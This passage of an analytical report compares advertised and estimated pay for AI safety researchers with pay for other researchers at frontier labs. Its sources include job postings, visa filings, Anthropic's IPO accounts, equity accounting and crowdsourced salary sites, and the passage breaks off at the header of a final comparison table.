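Differences in pay between employers can reflect the employers' wealth as well as the type of work. Comparing a safety job with another research job at the same lab avoids this problem, so it is the most direct public test of whether labs pay less for safety work. Ideally the two jobs would also have the same seniority, but of the three labs, only Google clearly links its pay ranges to level.

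| Lab | Safety research | Other research | Safety midpoint relative to other |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety, August: $174,000–$253,000 | Senior research scientist: $174,000–$252,000 | Same |
| OpenAI, June | Misalignment: $295,000–$445,000 | Post-training: $295,000–$555,000 | 13% lower |
| OpenAI, October | Safety oversight: $380,000–$500,000 | Synthetic RL: $295,000–$445,000 | 19% higher |
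| Anthropic, August | Safeguards: $350,000–$500,000 | Code RL: $500,000–$850,000 | 37% lower |
| Anthropic, undated | Interpretability: $350,000–$850,000 | Pretraining: $350,000–$850,000 | Same |

Google DeepMind's advertisements show no sign of a pay penalty for safety work. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) has the same salary range as the AGI safety job, and both are within $1,000 of the senior research scientist's range. Google sets ranges by role, level and location, so jobs with nearly identical ranges are probably at the same level. A general research job, *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind*, pays less, at $147,000 to $211,000, but it looks more junior. Its advertisement lists only one year's experience running a research agenda as preferred.

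How OpenAI's advertised pay for safety jobs compares with its pay for post-training jobs depends on the month. In June it was offering up to $555,000 for post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Another post-training job already had a range of $380,000 to $500,000. Safety jobs had lower ranges, and *Researcher, Alignment Science* started at $250,000, perhaps because the company would consider less experienced people. On 10 August, OpenAI was still advertising $295,000 to $445,000 for a job reducing frontier risks.

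By early October OpenAI was advertising several safety jobs at $380,000 to $500,000, including ones in safety oversight and in robustness and safety training. At the same time it advertised *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, a job training models on artificial data and environments, at $295,000 to $445,000. Safety researchers seem to have caught up with the better-paid part of the research staff but not overtaken it, since OpenAI also offers $380,000 to $500,000 for research on Codex, its coding agent.

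One likely reason is that OpenAI recruits for both kinds of work from the same pool. In its agent safety advertisement, OpenAI tells applicants that they don't need experience in safety or alignment. A strong engineer who could join either team would have little reason to accept a starting salary $85,000 lower to work on safety.

Anthropic has the widest pay gap. *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) advertises a job training models to write software, with minimum pay of $500,000, which is the maximum for the company's safeguards and alignment jobs. Anthropic updated the Code RL and safeguards advertisements within a minute of each other on 21 August, so the difference isn't due to timing.

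Anthropic has advertised some safety research jobs at a higher pay range than others. It offered $350,000 to $850,000 for a research scientist in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to a job board's copy of the advertisement. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* lists the same range for a job on the first and largest stage of training.

Anthropic may have two adjacent pay bands, $350,000–$500,000 and $500,000–$850,000. Alignment jobs would fall in the lower band and coding jobs in the upper one, while interpretability and pretraining jobs, at $350,000–$850,000, would be open to candidates in either. In that case the 37% gap would reflect seniority, not lower pay for researchers at the same level. This is a guess based on round numbers. Even if it is right, a company could still underpay safety researchers by grading them lower than equally experienced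 people who work on coding.

Job advertisements from the three labs don't support a general claim that safety research has lower base pay. There may be a real difference in base pay at Anthropic, and equity may differ at any of the three labs.

### What a range can hide

The midpoint of an advertised salary range is a poor estimate of average pay when the range covers several job levels. If Anthropic hired ten people under its $350,000 to $850,000 pretraining advertisement, nine at $360,000 and one at $850,000, their average salary would be $409,000, almost a third less than the $600,000 midpoint.

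Actual offers can also fall outside the range. The state laws govern the employer's estimate, so a lab that estimated in good faith can still pay more to hire an exceptional candidate. OpenAI's self-improvement job is open in San Francisco and London, but the advertisement gives a single range in dollars and warns that base pay may vary with the local market, so a London researcher's salary could be well below $380,000.

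Classifying the jobs takes some judgement. OpenAI's advertisement for its reasoning team describes work on "AI alignment and capabilities", although the team's main purpose is to make models reason better. Under the narrow definition of a safety researcher, the job counts as other research, but a keyword search for "alignment" would classify it as safety. Labs and CAISI both use the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't indicate the field, so an analyst has to read the description.

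Job boards also make mistakes when they copy lab advertisements. Fast AI Jobs' copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) gives the correct salary range in the text but "$350,000 – $350,000" at the top. The site publishes a median of $300,000 for research engineers, based on 89 salaries. If it calculates the median from the figures at the top of each page, mistakes like this one can pull it down.

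Old copies of job advertisements show how pay ranges have changed. A job board run by an investor has a copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) at $310,000 to $460,000, and another board has an earlier version of OpenAI's synthetic RL advertisement with the same range. OpenAI therefore once advertised the same pay for a safety job and a non-safety job, but later lowered both ends of the synthetic RL range by $15,000.

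### H-1B wage records

Visa records come closer than job advertisements to what a particular person was offered. Before sponsoring someone for an H-1B, a temporary American visa for jobs that normally need a degree, an employer must file a labor condition application with the Department of Labor. In it, the employer promises to pay at least the actual wage or the prevailing wage, whichever is higher. The actual wage is what the employer pays people with similar experience in the same job at the same place, and the prevailing wage is an estimate of typical pay for the occupation in that area.

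The department checks the form for gaps and obvious errors, usually within seven working days, before certifying it. Certification confirms only that the employer made the promise in proper form. An official may never have compared the salary with a payslip, and the person may not have got the visa or started work.

The offered wage, which can be a single amount or a range, is the useful figure for analysts. It is normally base salary, because it excludes shares and bonuses that the employer hasn't guaranteed. The prevailing wage is a legal minimum and a poor guide to lab pay. OpenAI's safety jobs now start at $380,000, far above even the 90th percentile for the nearest official occupation.

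The department publishes the applications as spreadsheets, which it updates every quarter. Several free websites copy them and add a search box. To find a lab, an analyst has to search for its legal name, such as "Anthropic, PBC", and keep only the certified applications. The analyst then has to remove repeats, because employers may have to file again when they extend a visa or move someone to another city, so one researcher can appear several times. A single application can also cover several workers. The spreadsheets don't name the workers, but each employer must keep a file that lists the wage rate, and anyone can ask to see that file.

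Business Insider examined filings from early 2025 and found an average salary of about $292,000 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI, with individual salaries ranging from $200,000 to $530,000. The average for 14 technical staff at Anthropic was about $387,500, with salaries ranging from $300,000 to $690,000. Anthropic's average was a third higher, but the samples are so small that a couple of senior hires could explain much of the difference.

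The highest Anthropic salary in the visa records was above the maximum in all three versions of the company's alignment advertisement. It could be an offer above an advertised range or the salary of someone who didn't work on safety. The records give a job title and an occupation code but no description of the work, so they can't be used to tell which it was, or to repeat the comparison between safety and other research. Google's filings are even harder to use because they cover thousands of engineers outside DeepMind.

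The records also leave out American citizens and permanent residents. Many of the most accomplished foreign researchers are missing too, because they can use the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which requires no labor condition application. Average pay in H-1B filings may therefore be too low an estimate for the researchers labs compete hardest to hire.

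## Company accounts and stock-market filings

Company accounts give the value of employees' shares, which job advertisements and visa records leave out, but only as a total for the whole workforce. Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. Anthropic filed it with the US stock-market regulator as *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

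### Anthropic's staff bill

In the first half of the year, the period covered by the October prospectus, Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion, 486% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Of the increase of about $2.6 billion, $1.9 billion was stock-based compensation and $510 million was cash pay.

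A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited results for July to September, including an employee bill of $1.7 billion. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that this came to $106,920 per employee per month.

The filing lists a headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September. Dividing $1.7 billion by that gives about $320,800 per employee for the quarter, or $106,900 a month. At that rate, the annual figure would be about $1.28 million per employee.

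Business Insider reported what the bill includes, and *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) relayed the breakdown in Chinese. The table converts the bill to a yearly rate per employee.

| Component | Third quarter of 2026 | Yearly rate per employee |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stock-based compensation expense | $1.1 billion | $830,000 |
| Salaries, bonuses, benefits and employer payroll tax | about $0.6 billion | $453,000 |
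| Total | $1.7 billion | $1,283,000 |

Employer payroll tax goes to the government, so even the second row is higher than what staff received.

The published average is too low because its headcount includes many people who had worked for only part of the quarter. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to the 5,300 in the count. If the workforce grew at a steady percentage rate over those 21 months, it averaged about 4,700 in the third quarter, and the cost per employee would be about $1.45 million a year, 13% more than the published average implies.

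One quarter is also a weak basis for a yearly figure. On the same assumption about hiring, the first-half bill is about $1.9 million per employee a year. A one-off charge in the first half could explain the difference, and so could a burst of hiring, because the estimate assumes steady growth.

### How accountants value shares

Stock-based compensation expense made up about 65% of the third-quarter bill. Under American accounting rules, a company calculates it in stages.

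The company first values the award on the day it grants it. For restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to hand over shares later, the value is normally the number of shares multiplied by the share price. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price", so the company values it with a formula, usually based on the share price, the exercise price, how long the employee is likely to hold the option, and how much the share price tends to move.

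The company then spreads that value over the vesting period. A grant worth $800,000 that vests evenly over four years typically adds $200,000 a year to expenses. If the employee leaves early, the company stops recording the expense and reverses any already recorded for shares the employee never earned. It doesn't revise the original value when the share price changes.

Private companies often attach a second condition to RSUs, under which staff receive the shares only if the company lists on a stock market or someone buys it. Accountants don't treat a listing as probable until it happens, so the company records no expense for these RSUs beforehand. When it lists, it must record the expense for all the work staff have already done towards them. Uber, for example, recorded $3.9 billion of stock-based compensation in the quarter it listed in 2019, mostly because of the listing.

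If the $800,000 grant had this condition and the company listed after three years, the company would record at least $600,000 of expense in one quarter. Multiplying that quarter by four would suggest that the researcher received at least $2.4 million of equity a year, or at least three times the value of the whole four-year grant.

Anthropic was recording more than $1 billion a quarter in expense for employee equity before it listed, so a large share of that equity can't have depended on a listing to vest. Any catch-up charge for the rest would appear in its accounts for the fourth quarter of 2026. Analysts should check for one before using that quarter to estimate pay.

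### One grant, three values

Suppose the $800,000 grant consists of 8,000 RSUs at a share price of $100. The first 2,000 vest after a year, and the researcher sells them a year after that. The table compares the pre-tax results if the price rises and if it falls.

| First 2,000 shares | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share price at vesting | $200 | $50 |
| Share price at sale | $250 | $40 |
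| Expense in the company's accounts | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value at vesting | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Cash from the sale | $500,000 | $80,000 |

The company's accounts contain the same expense for restricted stock units (RSUs) whether the share price rises or falls after the grant. Payroll records would normally show the shares' value at vesting, and the researcher's bank statement would show the cash. If the researcher had options instead of RSUs and the price fell, the company would still have recorded an expense, but the researcher might get nothing, because nobody would pay $100 to exercise an option on a share worth $50.

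The value at grant best measures what the employer offered, and the value at vesting is closer to what the employee earned that year. Cash from a sale also depends on when the employee chose or was allowed to sell.

### The $44 million average

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on 19 November. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put Anthropic employees' holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That average is more than 50 times the yearly equity expense per employee in the table above.

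Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.774 billion shares under option and 1.027 billion RSUs. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) multiplies these 2.801 billion shares by the $83 IPO price to get $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees.

That figure is a total built up over several years, not a year's pay. None of the RSUs had met their service condition by the listing date, so $85 billion of the total was for shares that staff still had to earn by staying. Staff would also have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, at an average of $2.91 a share. Former employees may hold some of the options, in which case dividing the total by current staff makes the average per person too high. But the total leaves out shares that employees already owned outright.

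The exercise price helps explain why the recorded expense of the options was so small compared with the wealth they produced. Companies usually set this price at the value of a share on the day of the grant, because American tax law penalises a lower one. An option to buy a share can't be worth more than the share. If Anthropic followed the usual practice, and its accountants used the same share values, the options therefore cost it at most about $5.2 billion in its accounts. At the listing price, they were worth about $142 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising them.

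*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the share price then rose to $97.17 by the end of the first day. That added nearly $40 billion to the pool, or about $7.5 million per employee, almost six times the average yearly staff cost of $1.28 million. The gain does not change the expense Anthropic records for those awards.

The average is also a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If the first group consists of current staff, it is about 53% of the workforce, so the median holding would be around $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The 600 would together hold at least $60 billion. These are model estimates because the prospectus doesn't break the awards down by person.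 Fore cites a CNBC count of "at least 400" for holdings of $100 million or more.

The hiring date matters as much as the size of the grant. Suppose two researchers each receive $800,000 of RSUs, one when a share is worth $2.91 and the other when it is worth $40. At $83 a share, the first grant is worth $22.8 million and the second about $1.7 million, but the accounts would value both at $800,000.

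Employees other than the founders also receive Class E shares, which Anthropic created for the listing. These shares carry votes on a few matters but no right to dividends or sale proceeds, so they should count as zero in any measure of pay.

### Share sales

Some Anthropic staff sold shares privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. Fore notes that these terms apply to staff who aren't founders.

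Adding the proceeds of these sales to pay would count the same shares twice, because the shares already counted as pay when the company granted them or when they vested, depending on the measure. A later rise in the share price is an investment gain, which an outside shareholder would also have made.

If a company arranges for staff to sell shares at more than their fair value, accountants normally treat the excess as compensation. An employee who sells a share worth $100 for $120 in such a deal receives $20 of extra pay, and the company's expense rises by the same amount. A private share sale could therefore produce an unusually high staff bill in a single quarter.

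Restrictions on sales affect what equity is worth to its holder. A researcher with $5 million in one company's shares, most of which they can't yet sell, bears more risk than a researcher with $5 million in cash. Analysts might reasonably value the shares below their market price, but there is no standard discount, and company accounts don't include one.

### Donation matching

Anthropic also matches donations that employees make from their equity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus, which attributes $2.0 billion of "non-cash charges" in the third quarter to the programme. "Non-cash" means Anthropic didn't pay out money at the time, which fits a match made in shares.

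This charge is larger than the $1.7 billion employee bill, so it must be separate from it. It comes to about $377,000 per employee for the quarter. Including it would more than double the staff cost, to a yearly rate of about $2.8 million per employee.

Donation matching shouldn't count as pay, since the money goes to a charity rather than the employee. But it can still benefit someone who planned to give anyway. A researcher who wants a charity to receive $200,000 needs to donate only $100,000 if the employer matches the gift in full, and so keeps $100,000 that they would otherwise have given away. Because that benefit depends on how much a person wants to donate, it is fairest to report the match separately.

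In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the charge as a glimpse of enormous sums about to reach nonprofits. Some of that money could eventually raise salaries at charities that do safety research, and the higher pay would appear in their tax returns one or two years later.

Pay estimates also depend on whether they use a company's total or adjusted costs. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out both stock-based pay and the donation charges. A pay estimate based on adjusted costs would miss nearly two thirds of the company's employee costs.

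### OpenAI's $1.5 million average

News reports and recruiters often cite an average of $1.5 million in equity per OpenAI employee. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal analysis, published at the end of December 2025, of financial data that OpenAI had given to investors. The Journal divided the company's 2025 stock-based compensation by about 4,000 employees, which implies a total of roughly $6 billion.

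The Journal compared this with data from Equilar, a pay-analysis company, on 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public. OpenAI's average was about 34 times theirs. The article appeared before OpenAI could have completed its 2025 accounts, so the total for that year was probably at least partly a forecast.

OpenAI's $1.5 million is an accounting average for one year. It excludes salary and doesn't measure the size of a typical offer or the value of a typical employee's stake. The closest figure for Anthropic is the $830,000 of equity expense per employee, so OpenAI's figure is about 1.8 times as high.

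These figures do not show that OpenAI's staff did better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's expense includes options that it granted when its shares were worth very little, and those options later made many of its staff rich. A company whose share price has already risen will record a large expense for new grants even if they never gain value. The figures also cover different years, and OpenAI's is too old to describe what it now offers new researchers.

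### Google DeepMind

Alphabet's detailed quarterly accounts are of little use for estimating pay at Google DeepMind, which it owns, because Alphabet doesn't report the lab as a separate business. Since 2023 it has put the lab's costs under "Alphabet-level activities", together with some corporate expenses.

Alphabet's company-wide pay figures mostly reflect employees outside DeepMind. Alphabet recorded about $22.8 billion of stock-based compensation in 2024, or roughly $124,000 for each of its approximately 183,000 employees at the end of the year. It reported in its annual notice to shareholders that its median employee's total pay that year was about $332,000. Even if DeepMind's researchers earned several times as much, neither figure would change noticeably.

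DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files its own accounts. British law requires a company of its size to state its average number of employees and its spending on wages, social security and pensions, so readers can calculate the average cost per employee even if the accounts don't state it. The New York Times did this in 2017 with the 2016 accounts. Staff costs that year were $138 million and DeepMind had grown to 400 employees, which works out to $345,000 per employee.

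That figure is far too old to use as current pay, and newer accounts would not give an average for the whole lab. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in the United States, and the British subsidiary's headcount doesn't include staff on Google's American payroll. The treatment of equity also needs checking, because the shares are in Alphabet and the subsidiary may record their cost on a different line from wages.

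Accounts for local companies can still help estimate pay in a particular country. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) reports on options and RSUs that Anthropic granted through its Dublin operation. An average from such a source would estimate Dublin pay better than a worldwide average, though it would combine every kind of job there.

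### Safety researchers in a company average

Anthropic's $1.28 million average covers salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. The company doesn't publish staff costs for its safety teams, and neither the stock-based compensation expense nor the total number of options can be split between safety and other work.

Even a large change in safety researchers' pay would hardly affect a company's total staff costs. Suppose 200 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were safety researchers and each cost the average amount. If the company doubled their pay and no one else's, the companywide average would rise by less than 4%. An outsider couldn't tell whether that rise came from safety researchers' pay or from a few expensive hires in another team.

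A limited check suggests that safety researchers' cash pay is probably not far from the company average. The $453,000 of yearly cash costs per employee, which includes bonuses, benefits and payroll tax, falls within the range of base salaries that Anthropic advertises for safety research, $350,000 to $500,000. No similar check is possible for equity.

The average may be too high or too low for a safety researcher. Research staff may receive larger grants than support staff, which would make the average too low. But a few very large grants to executives or star researchers could raise it well above what most research staff receive. Someone who joined in September 2026 could have a far smaller holding than an administrator who joined in 2022, despite earning a higher salary.

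## Self-reported pay and press reports

Company accounts put a value on employees' shares but don't separate researchers from other staff. Pay-sharing websites show pay by job, because users enter their job title along with their salary, bonus and equity. Levels.fyi, the best known of these sites, is a common source for estimates of researchers' total pay at frontier labs.

### How Levels.fyi collects pay

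Levels.fyi began in 2017 as a side project for comparing job grades across technology companies, according to *Levels.fyi*, a St. Mary's University careers page. Each company has its own grades. In Exponent's *How Levels.fyi Brought Salary Transparency to the Tech Industry*, co-founder Zuhayeer Musa recalls workers asking where a Level 63 engineer at Microsoft would rank at Google. The founders started with the grades used at Google, Facebook and Amazon, then relied on users to submit other companies' grades and their own pay.

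Contributors enter their employer, job title, level, location, base salary, bonus and the yearly value of their shares. The site adds salary, bonus and shares to get total compensation. It checks some entries against documents. In February 2020 it launched a weekly email of "verified" salaries, according to Product Hunt's *Zuhayeer Musa*, and its founders told Product Hunt users that they required proof documents. An offer letter can prove that a company made an offer, but not that the person accepted it or that colleagues received anything similar.

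Matching levels is harder at labs that call most of their researchers "member of technical staff". If a contributor enters a senior researcher's pay under a mid-level grade, the mid-level average will usually be too high. The title also doesn't show whether someone works on safety, so these figures describe a lab's researchers in general.

Early Levels.fyi data came mostly from elsewhere in the industry. In *Base salary*, the machine learning engineer and writer Chip Huyen analysed 18,800 of the site's records from early 2020. Software engineers made up 65% of the records, and five big technology companies accounted for 40%. The seven most common jobs made up 88%, which left about 2,300 records for all other jobs combined, probably including research scientist. Median pay was $195,000 and the mean was $225,000. A median for one lab's researchers at one level will depend on far fewer records,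 so a few unusual offers can move it.

Levels.fyi also runs a job board. When an advertisement gives only base salary, the site adds its own estimate of total compensation, as Musa explained in *Behind the Scenes with Two New Salary Transparency Websites*. An analyst who mixed these estimates with users' submissions would be treating them as additional reports of pay.

### Putting a price on private shares

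Contributors from private companies have no stock-market price for valuing their equity. They may use the figure in their offer letter or the price from the latest funding round or a recent private share sale, and these can differ considerably.

Options are even easier to misreport. Suppose a researcher receives options on 10,000 shares worth $40 each, with an exercise price of $40, vesting over four years. One contributor might report the shares' full value, $100,000 a year, while another might report nothing because exercising the options today would bring no profit. An accountant would value the options somewhere between the two, so both reports would misstate total compensation.

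If a company's share price has risen since an entry was made, the entry tends to understate what staff now receive. Revaluing its equity at today's price overstates what the employer originally offered.

### Who reports, and when

People with standout offers are probably the most likely to submit their pay. *Where to Find Reliable Salary Data*, from the commercial careers site Orbyt, says they have more reason to post on Levels.fyi and similar sites. Levels.fyi also sells help with salary negotiation, which attracts people who are weighing up offers. Both make reported pay higher than a typical colleague's.

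Timing can bias the data in the opposite direction, because people often look up pay when they change jobs. New hires are therefore probably over-represented, and early employees, whose shares have gained most, under-represented. New hires make up much of Anthropic's workforce. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites data from People in AI showing that the company's pool of researchers had grown by about 150% and that their median time there was only 0.8 years. Recent offers would be a fairly good guide to what many of these researchers earn, but not to what those who joined when a share was worth a few dollars earn.

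The best-paid researchers may also avoid reporting their pay because a colleague could recognise them from their job title, level and city. The reported figures would then understate pay at the top.

Even people who report in good faith make mistakes. *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages* (2024) compares answers to a large German household survey with official employment records. About 71% of respondents understated their wages. Average reported and recorded wages were close, but the understatement grew with income, and the survey showed fewer very high and very low wages than the records did. These findings are only a partial guide to pay-sharing sites, whose users, unlike the German respondents, may post because they have a good offer to share.

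University staff seem to report their pay fairly accurately. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) matched professors' answers to public salary records at 89 institutions and found a correlation of about 0.75. Some of the mismatch arose because professors picked a salary from a menu of set values and the public record could cover a different year. The correlation can't reveal an error that everyone shares, since it would have been the same if every professor had overstated their salary by 10%.

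Longterm Wiki's *AI Paygrades* describes another crowdsourced collection, of job offers from AI labs and technology companies. The median offer is worth $326,613 in total, and the median base salary is $160,000. That base salary is $90,000 below the lowest minimum OpenAI advertised for safety research in June 2026, so the collection probably contains many older offers or many from lower-paying employers. Anthropic isn't among the employers listed.

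### Epoch AI's comparison

The widest published comparison of AI researchers' pay is *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its ballpark estimates range from about $50,000 a year for postdocs to more than $30 million for a few stars, with most researchers at frontier labs earning around $1 million. The figures come from four different kinds of source.

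| Group | Source of the estimate | Pay it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs | National Science Foundation report | Salary |
| Tenure-track professors | Taulbee Survey for 2024 | Nine-month salary |
| Frontier lab researchers | Levels.fyi, for OpenAI researchers at levels L4 and L5 | Base salary, bonus and a year's equity |
| Star researchers | News reports | Whole packages, as reporters describe them |

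The postdoc and professor figures are the most comparable because both are university salaries without shares, though professors can add summer pay. The postdoc figure looks low for computing, since people finishing computing doctorates in 2024 expected a median salary of $70,000 as postdocs. Using that number would cut the ratio of star pay to postdoc pay from about 600 to about 430.

The university figures aren't directly comparable with the lab estimate. In May 2026, when the essay came out, OpenAI was advertising a safety research job at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. If its researchers received about $1 million in total, more than half was equity and bonus. The estimate also covers only two grades at OpenAI, so it leaves out the company's most senior researchers and everyone at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

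The pay that Levels.fyi users reported for OpenAI may be too low. The company's average equity expense in 2025 was about $1.5 million per employee, which is more than the total pay those users reported. A few very large grants could explain the difference, or contributors may have valued their shares at old prices.

The lab and star figures both cover total compensation, but the lab figures are meant to be typical of a group, whereas journalists report the largest packages they hear about.

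Epoch AI argues that a huge gap in pay doesn't require a huge gap in ability. It applies economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", which arises when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace them. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to get the same two insights. If the model has a billion users, the third insight may be worth a lot of money.

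Star researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of a rival's expensive experiments. Under any of these explanations, their pay reflects what they are worth to one employer at one time, so it is a poor guide to the pay of researchers one level down, or of safety researchers whose work doesn't bring in customers.

### Packages of $100 million

In July 2025 the press reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to recruit researchers for its new superintelligence lab. 宁明亮 compares three companies' responses. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value a company could create. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different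 kinds of pay.

These accounts can all be true, because a package could be worth $100 million over several years, mostly in shares, without including a signing bonus of that size. Altman and Mann could hear from their own staff about Meta's offers, so their statements are good evidence that Meta made very large ones, but weaker evidence of what the final contracts contained. Meta knows what the contracts contain but has a reason to play them down, since its existing employees might want the same pay.

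Later reports gave higher figures. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Wired report that Meta had hired AI executives on packages worth up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year if spread evenly. Stone again said the reports were false. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later round-up from the same publisher, describes offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It would be a mistake to add these offers to the packages of people Meta hired, because an offer that someone turned down isn't pay.

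Confirmed figures for individuals are rare and mostly concern executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made $18 million in 2025, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. That figure excludes the value of the stake he already owned as a founder. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth more than $3.7 billion.

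None of these accounts identifies a safety researcher who received or turned down a nine-figure package. Meta was recruiting for a lab meant to build more capable models. The offers may still have affected safety researchers indirectly, because OpenAI began to improve its pay after losing staff to Meta.

One such package would distort the mean pay for the whole field. If 599 safety researchers earned $500,000 each and one earned $75 million, the mean would be about $624,000.

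### Surveys within the field

A survey within the AI safety community could avoid some of these problems by asking people at every kind of employer the same questions, but the field's surveys have mostly covered careers and opinions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the consultancy AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which covered subjects including demographics and personality. The respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, so a question about pay might have produced a useful comparison.

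MATS surveyed people who had been through its training programme and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports the results, covers stipends but not later salaries. Trainees received $4,800 a month in summer 2023, equivalent to $57,600 a year, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part for nothing. This suggests that some people accept low pay to enter the field, although alumni may find this easier to say once they have benefited from the programme. A later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes them as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

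A skew like that would distort the results of a pay survey. Suppose half of 100 researchers earn $300,000 and half earn $150,000, for an average of $225,000. If 60% of the higher-paid group reply but only 30% of the lower-paid group do, the response rate is 45% and the average among respondents is $250,000, which is 11% too high.

Surveys about pay in neighbouring communities are poor substitutes for data on AI safety researchers. In the forum thread *What is the average salary of someone at an EA-aligned organization?*, an answer based on a survey of people in effective altruism gives a median of $38,559 and a mean of $50,000. The person who answered urged caution because pay varied widely between organisations and the survey probably missed some of them. Animal Charity Evaluators asked effective altruism and animal charities how they set salaries, and 20 (39%) replied. When MATS reviewed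 its own salaries, Kidd used tax returns and Payfactors, a commercial benchmarking service.

*LinkedIn Salary* (2017) describes a better method. LinkedIn grouped members into cohorts, emailed a random selection from each and asked for their pay in return for a summary of the results. Random invitations stop the people with the best offers from volunteering, but not everyone invited will reply. There were only about 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, so a survey could invite them all. Its organisers would still have to hide results for small teams, where an average could reveal one person's salary.

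### Salary sites that estimate pay

Many salary websites publish figures for jobs about which they have few or no reports. In April 2026, Orbyt gave a US median of $160,000 for an "alignment researcher" and, in *AI Safety Researcher Salary* (2026), $195,000 for an "AI safety researcher", which is 22% more. The two titles mean nearly the same thing, and no obvious difference in the work explains the gap.

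The alignment figures are also inconsistent, as a chart puts total compensation at $232,000 for 2026 but a breakdown further down adds up to $192,000. The baseline comes from the official occupation code for data scientists, which isn't the closest code for AI research. Both titles have identical percentage premiums for the same skills, including 14% for fine-tuning language models and 10% for the programming language Rust, which looks more like a general formula than evidence about two jobs.

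Orbyt advertises 279,045 "unique salary data points", which is exactly its 3,445 job titles multiplied by its 81 cities. Each data point therefore appears to be a modeled estimate for one job in one city, rather than one person's pay. A note in Orbyt's *Google DeepMind leveling framework* describes the company's pay bands as "modeled over national medians, not reported offers".

For researchers at frontier labs, estimates built on national averages tend to be far too low. *Anthropic Salary* (2026), a page on Salary.com, puts the average Anthropic employee's salary at $123,211 a year. Around the same time, Anthropic was advertising alignment research jobs at a minimum of $350,000. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company's average staff cost, including equity, later exceeded $100,000 a month.

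## The figures on a common basis

Pay figures can differ because employers pay differently or because sources measure different things. Separating these causes requires comparing pay for the same kind of researcher, in one currency and at one year's prices. This section uses a technical safety researcher with several years' experience who leads projects but manages no staff.

### Matching the researchers

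For the labs, the base salary is $425,000, the midpoint of Anthropic's range for a safeguards research job that requires at least four years' experience. Total compensation, about $1 million, is Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI researchers' self-reported pay. It comes from a different lab and isn't specific to safety, but no source gives a total for safety researchers at any lab.

METR's six technical staff represent nonprofits because no other safety charity lists as many technical staff in its tax return. The closest university equivalent is an associate professor, who normally has tenure and runs a research group.

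CAISI has two pay bands for research scientists. A 2026 NIST notice requires applicants for the upper band, ZP-V, to have "designed and led" AI evaluation research from start to finish, while applicants for the lower band need only have carried out such research. ZP-V is therefore the better match. The choice is less certain at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which expects its research scientists to lead technical direction but doesn't tie that duty to a level. Level 6, one step below the top, seems closest.

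The table gives each amount in 2026 dollars, with the year of the original figure in brackets. A dash means no source supports a figure.

| Employer | Researcher | Base salary | Total compensation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
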